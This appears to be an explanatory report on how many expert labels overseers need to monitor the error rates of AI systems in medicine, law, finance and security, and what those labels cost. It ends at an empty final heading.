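# The cost of expert labels and the oversight of AI in medicine, law, finance and security

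## What expert labels are for and how many an overseer needs

An expert label is a qualified professional's recorded judgement on one case, such as "this contract summary omits a liability cap". Hospitals, law firms, banks and security teams now use AI systems for specialist work, and expert labels are their main way to learn how often those systems make mistakes. The practice is older than AI. Radiology departments audit their reports for discrepancies, and mortgage lenders re-examine a sample of their closed loans.

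Who can check an AI's output varies across medicine, law, finance and security. If a system reports a chest X-ray as normal, the patient cannot check that, but another radiologist can by reading the image again. If a system summarises a long supply contract and leaves out the cap on liability, the manager who asked for the summary to avoid reading the contract will probably learn of the omission only if a lawyer reads it. When a bank's system blocks a card payment as suspected fraud, the cardholder knows whether the payment was genuine, and a fraud investigator can often work it out from the account's history. When a security system marks an alert as harmless, only an analyst who has access to the logs and knows how to read them can tell whether an intruder set it off.

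People without the relevant training tend to look at the wrong features of an AI's answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about a medical condition. A novice may pay attention to its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it conveys the right urgency and separates established treatments from contested ones.

A label takes more than an expert's glance. For their evaluation of AI news reporting, Goldfarb and colleagues give candidate experts practice cases, have them apply a written protocol, and measure how far they agree. When two experts disagree, a senior expert settles the case, which is called adjudication. Experts often disagree. In legal document review, which means finding the documents relevant to a lawsuit, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, put a good result at about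 65% recall (the share of relevant documents found) and 65% precision (the share of found documents that are relevant). One expert would score roughly the same if a second expert did the marking.

An expert label settles one case, but an overseer, such as a hospital's safety lead, a bank's model-risk team or a regulator, wants to know the system's error rate. This is the share of its outputs that are wrong for a given kind of case over a given period. Monitoring means measuring that rate repeatedly while the system is in use, so that somebody notices a rise and acts on it. It is adequate if it supplies enough fresh, sound labels to detect a rise of a specified size within a specified time. Nobody can say how many labels are enough until both are specified.

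### Training, testing and monitoring

Developers use expert labels to train a system, to test it before release and to monitor it afterwards, and a label bought for one of these purposes often works poorly for another.

Training labels show a model what a good answer looks like. Developers may well prefer odd or difficult cases to typical ones if they teach the model more. Test cases must be new to the model, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being able to do the work. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore keep their test questions unpublished. They aim to keep 65% of the questions the same from one round to the next so that scores stay comparable, and they update the rest as the subject develops.

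Monitoring labels have to come from cases that arrive after release, so nobody can stockpile them. A team largely from Google, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, include expert review in all three phases of their scheme: building the base model, building the product, and monitoring after deployment. They continue after release because real questions often differ sharply from test questions, and because people change how they ask as they get used to a system. In some designs, experts can also correct a decision as they label it. For example, Gibbs, Tibshirani and Han (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send some of a system's decisions to an expert for review and correction, while keeping the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit.

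A developer testing a system before release must also decide when to stop. Even after the developer fixes every failure found so far, there may be other kinds that have not appeared yet. Statisticians have been able to estimate this risk since I. J. Good's work in 1953. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is about equal to the share of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 400 test sessions produced eight kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is around 8 in 400, or 2%.

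Developers look at the results as they go and stop when they like what they see, which invalidates an ordinary 95% guarantee. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that holds even if the developer checks after every session and stops at any point. For each candidate value of the chance of a new failure, the method runs an imaginary bet that gains a little with every session free of new failures and loses more when one appears. If the true chance were as high as the candidate value, the bet could not grow on average, so a bet that has grown large is evidence against that value. On records of coding agents doing real work, the bound was tighter than the one from Good's method with a correction for repeated looks.

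### The monitoring loop

Once a system is in service, its overseer should regularly sample its outputs, have experts label the sample, estimate the error rate, compare it with the last period's, and act if it has risen. In mortgage lending, written rules cover all these steps. Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), which binds lenders who sell home loans to that government-sponsored company, requires them to select loans for review at least monthly and to review every file in the random sample in full. Its *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) has the lender grade defects by severity, set a target defect rate and measure itself against the target at least quarterly. If a trend appears, the lender writes a plan that names the root cause, the people responsible and the time allowed. The sample has to include loans from each automated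 underwriting system and loans underwritten by hand.

The sample must be random because the errors people happen to notice are a poor guide to the rest. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider letting AI report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, which UK rules currently forbid. The usual discrepancy audits would then disappear, since there would be no human report to audit. Reports of harm would not replace them, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

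Software can detect some faults without an expert. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts catch jobs that run out of memory, and weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped receiving images. A person has to notice when the code finishes normally but outlines the wrong part of the image, and expert labels measure this kind of failure.

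Labelling should also be blind, because an expert who knows what the system concluded may drift towards agreeing with it. Grossman and Cormack warn that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered blind labelling in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case over chicken prices. An attorney who knew the case was to label 3,000 documents, mixed together with no sign of which set each came from or how anyone had coded it before.

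Many organisations struggle with comparison and action. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that participants in three workshops on the subject, run by the US standards agency NIST in 2025, asked whether anyone had set a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and what the plan was once an anomaly appeared. Participants also complained of a lack of high-quality labelled data to measure against. In medicine, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

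### How many labels an error rate takes

Suppose a system's true error rate is p and an expert labels n of its outputs, chosen at random. The share of errors in the sample will differ from p by chance, and the typical size of the difference (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To know the rate within a margin d, the overseer sets 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to d and solves for n:

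n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that gives

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² = 456.2

which rounds up to 457 labels. An overseer who finds 23 errors among them can put the rate at about 5%, and probably between 3% and 7%. Because the margin enters as a square, halving it to 1 point takes four times as many labels, about 1,825.

The number of labels needed hardly depends on how many outputs the system produces. For the same precision, a system with 10,000 outputs in the period needs 437 labels, and one with ten million needs 457. A fixed percentage is therefore an odd way to set a sample size. Fannie Mae lets lenders choose between reviewing 10% of their loans and drawing a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision, the standard used in the calculation above. For a lender with 500 loans a month, 10% is 50 loans, which gives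 a margin of error of about 6 points if the measured defect rate is 5%. A lender with 20,000 loans a month would review 2,000 and get a margin of about 1 point.

The formula needs a guess at the error rate before anyone has measured it. The cautious guess is 50%, which makes p(1 − p) as large as it can be. With that guess, a margin of 5 points takes 385 labels and a margin of 2 points takes about 2,400. This explains some sample sizes that lawyers treat as almost fixed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in legal review on a sample of exactly 2,399 documents.

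This arithmetic does not correct for wrong labels. If the experts miss a fifth of the real errors and wrongly flag 3% of the sound outputs, a true error rate of 5% will appear as about 6.9%, however many outputs they label.

### Detecting a rise

Knowing the rate within 2 points is not enough to notice that it has gone up by 3. Both periods' estimates carry chance error, and the overseer has to guard against two mistakes: raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and missing a change that is real. The usual convention allows a false alarm in 5% of comparisons (hence 1.96 again) and asks for an 80% chance of catching a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power and which adds 0.84. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, each period needs

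n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 5% and p₂ = 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 labels in each period. Slightly more exact versions give 1,059, so 1,060 is a reasonable working figure. An overseer who used only 457 labels in each period would detect this 60% increase in the error rate only about 45% of the time.

Some of the choices behind the figure of 1,060 are debatable. An overseer who cares only about rises in the rate can use a one-sided test, which needs about 830 labels in each period. Comparing the current rate with a fixed target, as mortgage lenders do, needs only about 480 labels even with a two-sided test, because a target has no sampling error of its own. This saving depends on the target being sensible.

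Other choices raise the number of labels needed. Dolin and colleagues recommend that the overseer first decide how much decline is tolerable, then test whether the decline exceeds that amount. This keeps people from acting on differences too small to matter to patients. But if a rise of 1 point is tolerable, only 2 of the 3 points between 5% and 8% count toward the test, and a one-sided test needs about 1,870 labels in each period instead of about 830.

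### Rare and grave errors

Some faults are serious enough that the overseer wants evidence that they almost never happen. If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance of seeing none in n random outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If experts label n random outputs and find no fault, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a fault is rarer than 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 labeled outputs, all free of the fault.

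The rule is a standard tool in drug safety, where trials often end without a single case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of trials, warns reviewers not to draw conclusions from a count of zero until they have asked how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long. The same warning applies to AI, because an expert who skims may also find no faults.

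Three thousand labels are enough only if none of them reveals a fault. If one does, the overseer needs about 4,740 labels in all to support the same claim. Even a system with a true fault rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 labels without a fault.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare fault is harder still. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 430 labels in each period. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, with the same confidence and power, takes about 23,500. The comparison depends on the number of faults found, and at 1 in 1,000 the experts must read a thousand outputs, on average, to find each one. The errors that overseers most fear, such as a missed tumour or an intrusion dismissed as harmless, are often rare. Sampling suspicious cases more heavily can help if someone can tell which cases are suspicious.

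Many serious errors are also in cases that nobody reviews, such as X-rays called normal, alerts called harmless, and documents that software judged irrelevant. In the chicken case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered a check of 3,000 documents, 2,000 of them drawn from those the software had excluded from human review. The other 1,000 were split equally between documents the review had marked relevant and documents human reviewers had rejected. The attorney's labels on each sample were scaled up to the size of the group it came from to estimate recall. If the review had missed too many important documents, it would continue, and the check would be repeated as needed.

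An invented example shows how imprecise such an estimate can be. Suppose the review found 30,000 relevant documents and the software set aside a million unread. The attorney samples 2,000 of that million and finds 20 relevant ones. The best guess is that 10,000 relevant documents remain there, which puts recall at 75%. But because this estimate rests on only 20 documents, the 95% range for the missing documents runs from about 5,600 to 14,400, and recall could be anywhere from 68% to 84%, even before accounting for the human reviewers' mistakes. Grossman and Cormack therefore object to lawyers who quote "±2%" for a sample of 2,400, because that margin applies to a share of the whole collection and the margin on recall is several times wider. They think such a sample can reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

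### Why subgroups multiply the bill

An average error rate can barely change even when errors rise sharply in one group of cases. Suppose a hospital's system has a 5% error rate throughout, and then the rate triples to 15% in one specialty that supplies a tenth of the cases. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 6%, and an overseer needs about 8,200 labels in each period to detect that change. About 140 from the affected specialty alone would be enough, but only if the overseer was already watching that specialty.

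The sample-size formulas don't depend on the size of the group, so each group that needs its own answer needs roughly its own full sample. Nash and colleagues want performance tracked across patient subgroups and clinical settings, partly because some studies have found AI less sensitive in minority ethnic groups. Fannie Mae requires lenders to sample the loans they originate separately from those they acquire. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to each age and gender group separately. A contract tool may summarise New York leases well but Scottish leases badly, and labelling more New York leases won't reveal the problem.

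| What the overseer wants to know | Labels for one group | Labels for ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate near 5%, within 2 points | 457 | 4,570 |
| Whether the rate rose from 5% to 8% (each period) | 1,060 | 10,600 |
| That a fault is rarer than 1 in 1,000, with none found | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Whether a 1-in-1,000 fault has doubled (each period) | 23,500 | 235,000 |

Multiplying by ten gives too few labels. Ten separate comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one when nothing has changed. Keeping the chance for the whole set at 5% requires a stricter test for each group, which raises the 1,060 labels to about 1,790. Splitting the original 457 labels among the ten groups would not work, since each would get about 46, giving a margin of error of more than 6 percentage points on a rate of 5%.

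Small groups may also have too few cases, even when enough experts are available. If an AI produces 100 outputs a month in one specialty and an expert labels every one, collecting 1,060 labels takes almost 11 months, and comparing two such periods takes nearly two years. The overseer can accept the delay, detect only much larger rises in the error rate, or pool the specialty with others and hope that their error rates rise together.

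## What an expert label costs

An overseer who needs 457 labels, or 1,060, must pay a professional for the time each one takes. Five minutes of a doctor's time costs about $3 at the low end of the rates hiring platforms now advertise, and about $42 at the $500 an hour some researchers assume. Each label costs more than the doctor's time, because someone also has to find the doctor, write the instructions and settle cases where two doctors disagree.

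### The parts of the price

The core of the price is the time an expert spends on a case, multiplied by the hourly rate and by the number of experts who label each case. Adjudication adds to that, and so does the margin of any outside company that supplies the experts. There are also one-off costs: writing the guidelines, training the experts to apply them, and recruiting and vetting the experts in the first place. As a formula:

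price per label = (1 + v) × (k × t × r + a × s × q) + F / n

Here k experts each spend t hours on a case at an hourly rate of r. A fraction a of the cases goes to an adjudicator, who spends s hours on each at an hourly rate of q. The vendor adds a markup of v, and the one-off costs F are spread over n labels.

In an invented example, two doctors each spend five minutes on a case at $150 an hour, which costs $25. A quarter of the cases go to a senior doctor for ten minutes at $200 an hour, which adds $8.33 to the average case. A 30% markup brings the total to $43.33. If the buyer wants 500 labels, one-off costs of $10,000 add $20 per label, for a total of about $63. That is about five times the $12.50 that five minutes of one doctor's time would cost. A buyer of 5,000 labels would pay about $45 each, because the one-off costs fall to $2 per label. Small monitoring programmes therefore pay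 more per label than large ones.

Buyers can easily underestimate how long expert work takes. *FLARE* (Idoko, Paudel and colleagues, 2026), a method for working out whether a hospital should adopt an AI system, averages estimates of the shortest, most likely and longest time for each task. If a typical case takes five minutes, the quickest three and the slowest 16, the average is eight. A budget based on five minutes per case would cover less than two-thirds of the work.

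A hospital that asks its own radiologists to label cases pays for their time, even though it receives no invoice. Idoko and colleagues calculate the cost of staff time with a standard accounting method. They divide the yearly cost of a group of staff by the hours it is available to work, after subtracting leave, meetings and breaks. Suppose a radiologist costs the hospital $400,000 a year for 2,000 paid hours, of which 1,600 are available for work. An hour of labelling then costs $250, compared with $200 if the hospital divides by paid hours.

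Rejected work adds to the cost of expert labels. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, reports that 5,797 scoring rubrics were created, of which 3,060 passed a consistency check and 1,646 went into use. If every rubric had taken the same time to write, the cost per rubric used would have been about 3.5 times the cost of writing one.

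### Hourly rates in late 2026

AI companies hire professionals through online platforms to write and grade material for their models. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the hourly rates on these platforms' public job boards, where 3,988 open roles stated a rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The gap was smaller in other kinds of work, where the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

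| Field | Highest platform median, per hour | Lowest platform median, per hour | Five minutes at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | $3.08 to $15.00 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $1.67 to $11.75 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | $1.50 to $15.00 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $2.50 to $9.17 |
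| Red-teaming and AI safety, roles open to US residents | $150 (AfterQuery) | $50 (Mercor) | $4.17 to $12.50 |

The rows nearest to security are software and IT, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Reading alerts is a different job from either, so these rates are only a rough guide to what a security analyst would charge.

These medians cover different mixes of workers. "Medicine and nursing" can include both surgeons and newly qualified nurses, so a platform that mostly recruits surgeons will have a high median even if it pays each profession the going rate. For the same reason, the $37 median is a poor guide to the cost of hiring a cardiologist. The first four rows also include roles outside the United States, so some of the gap probably reflects different pay levels between countries.

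Advertised rates can differ from what people earn. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and up to $120 for software engineers. The $400 is a maximum, and it is nearly three times the highest platform median for law. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) gives a better sense of actual earnings. It reports that the platform Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. That average could come from an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, or equally from longer hours at lower rates. In either case, few of these contractors can be working full days at $300 an hour.

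Hiring a lawyer through a law firm costs much more than hiring one through a platform. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) puts the billing rates of large US law firms at about $500 to $900 an hour. That rate also covers the firm's offices, support staff and profit, but it is what a company would pay to have its usual law firm check an AI's contract summaries. Even at these 2021 rates, the highest platform median for law is only 16% to 28% of what a large firm charges.

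An overseer cannot always use freelance contractors, even when they are cheaper. AI companies can often give contractors invented or public cases, but monitoring means checking outputs about real patients, clients and account holders. A hospital may be unable to show patient records to a freelance doctor on a platform, and a company may not want a stranger to read its contracts. In those cases, the overseer has to pay the rates of its own staff or of a firm already bound by confidentiality.

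The highest figure in circulation for doctors is $500 an hour for oncologists. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) say that labelling by an expert oncologist can cost up to that much. They cite *CancerGUIDE* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, so the two papers amount to one source. In a cost example, they use this maximum as the ordinary rate. Their method of choosing cases saves 25 five-minute labels on a set of medical texts, and they value this saving at $1,041.67. At $180 an hour, the highest platform median for medicine, it is worth $375.

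### Two labelling budgets

CUAD is a public collection of 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses, sorted into 41 categories such as governing law and uncapped liability. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated its value at over $2 million, and people still cite it as an example of how expensive legal labels are. The estimate assumes at least four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, 5 to 10 minutes per review, and $500 an hour. With exactly four reviews, those figures give a range:

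9,283 × 4 × 5/60 × $500 = $1.55 million

9,283 × 4 × 10/60 × $500 = $3.09 million

Hendrycks and colleagues call their figure conservative, although the lower end of their own assumptions falls below it. The larger problem is that they assumed the hourly rate. Law students did the main labelling, and experienced lawyers checked its quality. The same hours would cost between $440,000 and $870,000 at the highest platform median for law in late 2026, $141 an hour, and between $62,000 and $124,000 at the lowest, $20. The estimated value of this one dataset can therefore vary fiftyfold, depending on the assumed hourly rate and labelling time.

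The hours are more informative than the dollars. On these assumptions, labelling took between 3,100 and 6,200 hours, excluding preparation. Each student had 70 to 100 hours of training before labelling any contracts, and the team wrote more than 100 pages of rules. The project involved dozens of people, and if 30 of them were students, their training alone took 2,100 to 3,000 hours. The upper figure is close to the low estimate for labelling. A buyer who trains experts this thoroughly needs to keep them for a long time, or training will make up most of the price.

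CUAD also shows why legal labels can take much longer than medical ones. Its average contract is 18 pages long, so a careful reading at 5 to 10 minutes a page takes between an hour and a half and three hours. A lawyer checking whether an AI's summary left something out may have to read the whole contract this way, which costs between about $210 and $420 at $141 an hour. CUAD's contracts came from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and are more complicated than most, and a lawyer looking for a single clause would be quicker. Even so, a label that takes two hours instead of five minutes affects a budget more than most differences in hourly rate do.

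A more recent paper, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), reports an actual payment. The project adapted 80 cases for use in Japan from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Under the original criteria, an AI might have to give a Brazilian emergency number, for example, where a Japanese patient should call 119. An AI model drafted the changes and a specialist revised them. Two other doctors then checked each case and used its criteria to grade one AI answer.

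The plan allowed 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of the other doctors, or about 80 hours in total. The doctors received about 860,000 yen, or 10,750 yen an hour. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about $5,700 in total and $72 an hour. Nobody logged the actual hours, so if the doctors overran the plan, they earned less per hour.

The budget leaves out adjudication. The two doctors graded 911 criteria with identical wording and disagreed on about 220 of them (24%), or nearly three per case. A group of the paper's authors, centred on its physicians, settled these disagreements and decided what to do about the criteria that the doctors had flagged for revision. A hospital that copied the method would need to pay somebody for this work on top of the 80 hours.

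The AI drafts probably saved doctors a good deal of time. The specialists accepted the draft for 81% of the criteria and rewrote 4% from scratch. Later checks somewhat ease the worry that doctors who start from a draft will accept things they would never have written. The reviewing doctors did not know where each criterion came from, and they asked for changes to 5.0% of the accepted drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' own rewrites.

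Hisada and colleagues spent $60 on commercial AI models, some to answer the health questions and others to grade the answers. They paid the doctors about a hundred times as much to produce the grading criteria and the labels that showed whether the machine graders could be trusted. The $60 excludes the initial drafting and about 50 hours of computing on the laboratory's own hardware.

### Why experts disagree

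Some disagreements between experts come from simple mistakes. For example, an expert who is tired or in a hurry misses a line in a contract that another expert catches. More time or a second reading fixes this kind of error.

Other disagreements come from the instructions. HealthBench combined criteria from several physicians, and in one case about postnatal depression the criteria contradicted each other. An answer lost 10 points for recommending a change to the medication schedule without advising the patient to consult her psychiatrist, but gained 7 for suggesting that she could split or skip a dose. The same case penalised advice to drink more caffeine while breastfeeding and rewarded advice to use caffeine against drowsiness. The Japanese team resolved the second conflict by specifying that about 200 to 300 mg of caffeine a day has little effect on breast milk. A rule like that takes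 some expert time once and then prevents the same disagreement in later cases.

Experts can also understand the instructions perfectly and still disagree about what is acceptable. Shah and colleagues attribute disagreements over clinical notes to differences in specialty norms, tolerance for risk and ideas about what a note is for. Similarly, one mortgage reviewer may accept an employer's letter as proof of income where another wants payslips, and a security analyst who knows that a server is due for maintenance may dismiss an alert that a colleague would escalate. Adding experts does not remove this kind of disagreement, because there may be no correct answer until the organisation chooses a standard.

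The doctors in the Japanese project agreed on 75.6% of their gradings. Since they had only two options, met or not met, they would have agreed on about half by chance. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.51

By convention this counts as moderate agreement. The doctors were grading against detailed written criteria, and doctors simply asked whether an answer was good would probably agree less. In the study by Shah and colleagues, rankings of AI notes based on two clinicians' rubrics had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.38 to 0.43 in the later rounds, partly because most of the notes were by then so good that they differed little in quality.

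In law, Grossman and Cormack give a figure of about 65% recall and 65% precision. At those rates, one lawyer finds 65% of the documents that another calls relevant, and 65% of the first lawyer's choices are also the second's. The two therefore agree on only about 48% of the documents that either calls relevant.

Simple percentages of agreement can mislead overseers because errors are usually rare. Two experts who paid no attention and flagged 5% of outputs at random would agree on 90.5% of outputs, nearly always because neither had flagged anything. When the doctors in Hisada and colleagues' study reviewed whether each criterion needed changing, they agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was close to zero because they had approved almost everything. A more useful measure is how often both experts flag an output, given that at least one of them has flagged it.

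### What expert error does to the measured rate

Suppose that 3% of a system's outputs are wrong, and that an expert mislabels 5% of cases, whether the output is right or wrong. The expert correctly flags 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.077

The measured error rate is 7.7%, more than twice the true rate. Good outputs are so much more common than bad ones that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are real errors. Only 37% of the outputs the expert flags are wrong.

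If three experts label every case independently and the majority decides, the label is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The measured rate falls to 3.7%, but this takes three times as much expert time. The buyer can get the same result for less by showing the third expert only the cases on which the first two disagree, because the third cannot change the outcome when they agree. Two experts who each make independent mistakes on 5% of cases will disagree on 9.5%, so the average case needs 2.1 readings instead of three. Using two readers and an adjudicator works in much the same way, but adjudicators tend to be senior and expensive, and one who sees the first two opinions is no longer independent of them.

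An error rate of 5% may be too low for the experts. If the Japanese doctors' disagreements all came from independent mistakes, each doctor would have been wrong about 14% of the time. One expert with that error rate would measure a true rate of 3% as 16%, and a majority of three would still measure it as 8%. This calculation is rough because some of the disagreements were about what a criterion meant, and in those cases neither doctor was exactly wrong. But it suggests that an overseer should try to improve the guidelines before paying for a third reader.

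Experts also make some of the same mistakes, because they learned from the same textbooks and read the same ambiguous instructions. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of expert error come from cases that mislead every expert in the same way. A majority vote of three experts would then measure the 3% error rate as 5.1%, so tripling the cost helps much less than in the first calculation. Adding more experts cannot bring the measured rate below 4.9%.

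An overseer who knew exactly how often the experts were wrong could work backwards from 7.7% to the true 3%. But a small mistake about the experts' error rate makes this correction inaccurate. If the experts mislabel 5% of cases and the overseer believes they mislabel 4%, the corrected rate is 4.0%. If the overseer believes they mislabel 6%, it is 1.9%.

A second or third opinion on each case is often worth the money when the overseer wants to know the actual error rate. To detect a rise in that rate from 5% to 8%, it is better to label more cases once. With single experts who mislabel 5% of cases, the overseer needs about 2,080 labels in each period, up from about 1,060 with perfect experts. With two readers and a third for disputed cases, about 1,180 cases per period are enough, but they take about 2,480 readings. Single labels are cheaper because the experts' false alarms appear in both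 periods and cancel out in the comparison. This works only if the experts are equally careful in both periods. If they become stricter, the measured error rate will rise even though the system has not changed.

### Do AI companies drive up the price?

AI companies' demand for expert time has grown quickly. According to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January and at most $10 million a year earlier. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

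Platforms can earn more by selling more hours at the same rate, so rising revenue does not show that an hour of expert time has become more expensive. The amount of work they buy is also small compared with whole professions. If Mercor's contractors earned $90 an hour on average, $4 million a day would buy about 44,000 hours, or around 5,600 people working eight-hour days. These people come from many fields, and the United States alone has more than a million lawyers, so demand on this scale is unlikely to raise lawyers' pay in general.

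Demand from AI companies could particularly affect the experts overseers need. Most labelling is part-time work, so AI companies and overseers compete for the few hours a week a professional is willing to work. In a small subspecialty, such as the radiology of children's brains, a few large projects could take up most of those hours. If an AI company will pay whatever it takes to finish a project on time, a hospital that needs 50 cases read each month may have to match the rate or wait.

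These rates would affect hospitals, courts and regulators differently. A hospital that recruits through a platform pays the advertised rates. If it relies on its own staff to audit AI outputs as a professional duty, it pays no more at first, but a doctor who can earn $180 an hour in the evening has less reason to audit for free. In litigation, the parties usually pay for document review. A large firm that can bill a lawyer at $500 an hour has little reason to release them for platform work at $141, but freelance document reviewers, who earn far less than the platform rate, may well switch. Regulators are probably the most exposed, because public pay scales rarely let them match a higher offer.

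AI companies' spending also lowers some labelling costs for others. Platforms have recruited and vetted thousands of professionals, which reduces the one-off costs for the next buyer. Some of the resulting material is public. Hisada and colleagues could adapt a case in about an hour of doctors' time because OpenAI had released HealthBench under a licence that allowed changes. An overseer might therefore pay a higher hourly rate but still spend less on guidelines and recruitment. The best test of the overall effect would be to track what hospitals and regulators pay for the same kind of review over several years, and compare specialties that AI companies recruit from heavily with those they mostly ignore.

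## Labels supplied by events, and why they come late

Later events reveal some of an AI system's errors without an expert's review. For example, a cardholder disputes a payment that the bank's system approved, a borrower stops repaying, or a biopsy finds cancer where a scan looked clear. The labels these events supply are outcome labels. They cost the overseer little, because the bank has to handle the dispute and the clinic has to do the biopsy anyway.

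An event does not always show whether the system made a mistake. A borrower who loses a job may default on a loan that was a sound risk, and a tumour found a year after a scan may have been too small to see on the scan. Some cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves. When a system predicts risk, the overseer has to look at many outcomes together. If the system gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default, and no single default proves its estimate wrong.

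### What events reveal in each profession

Finance gets the most outcome labels. Every approved card payment ends up with one, because the bank treats a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it in time. Some of these labels are wrong. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, and the bank records any fraud they overlook as genuine.

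In medicine, an error usually comes to light only if the patient has further tests or falls ill. In security, an intrusion that an AI system classified as harmless gets a label only if someone later discovers the intruder.

Law may get the fewest labels from events, because most contracts and most legal advice are never challenged. Suppose a tool leaves the liability cap out of 1,000 contract summaries, one contract in 50 leads to a serious dispute, and one dispute in ten depends on the cap. Disputes would then reveal only two of the 1,000 omissions, and might take years to do so, because in England a party usually has six years to sue after a breach of contract.

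Other legal work gets quicker feedback. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check the cases cited in a court filing, and a land registry will reject a defective form. So the expectation seems right for contracts and advice but wrong for litigation. Feedback on dismissed security alerts may be as poor as feedback on contracts. This comparison is inferred from how each profession works, because nobody can count errors that are never discovered.

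| Task | Event that supplies the label | Usual wait | Cases left without a sound label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Cardholder's dispute, or none in time | Days to months | Blocked payments and unnoticed frauds |
| Loans | Default or repayment | Months to years | Rejected applicants |
| Medical scans | Biopsy, surgery or later illness | Days to years | Most patients with a normal result |
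| Reported software flaws | An exploit that works | Minutes to hours | Flaws the system missed |
| Dismissed security alerts | Discovery of an intruder | Unpredictable | Nearly all |
| Court filings | Objection from the opponent or judge | Weeks to months | Errors nobody challenges |
| Contracts and advice | Dispute over the point in question | Often years | Nearly all |

### Labels from running code

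In security, an overseer can sometimes produce the event instead of waiting for it. If an AI system reports that a flaw in a web server lets outsiders read private files, it can also write an exploit, a program that tries to use the flaw. A tester plants a secret file on a copy of the server and runs the exploit. If the exploit retrieves the file, the flaw is real, and no one has to judge the report.

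A failed exploit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The exploit itself may have a bug, or the copy may have different settings from the real server, so someone has to investigate before counting the report as a false alarm. Running exploits also measures only the share of reported flaws that are real, not how many flaws the system missed. Software tests have a similar limit, because code that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried.

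Security companies also run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a harmful program can do no damage. But antivirus companies receive millions of files a day, and even the companies' large cloud systems cannot run them all, as Botacin and Gomes point out in *Towards more realistic evaluations* (2025). The remaining files have to wait or go without a label.

### How long the labels take

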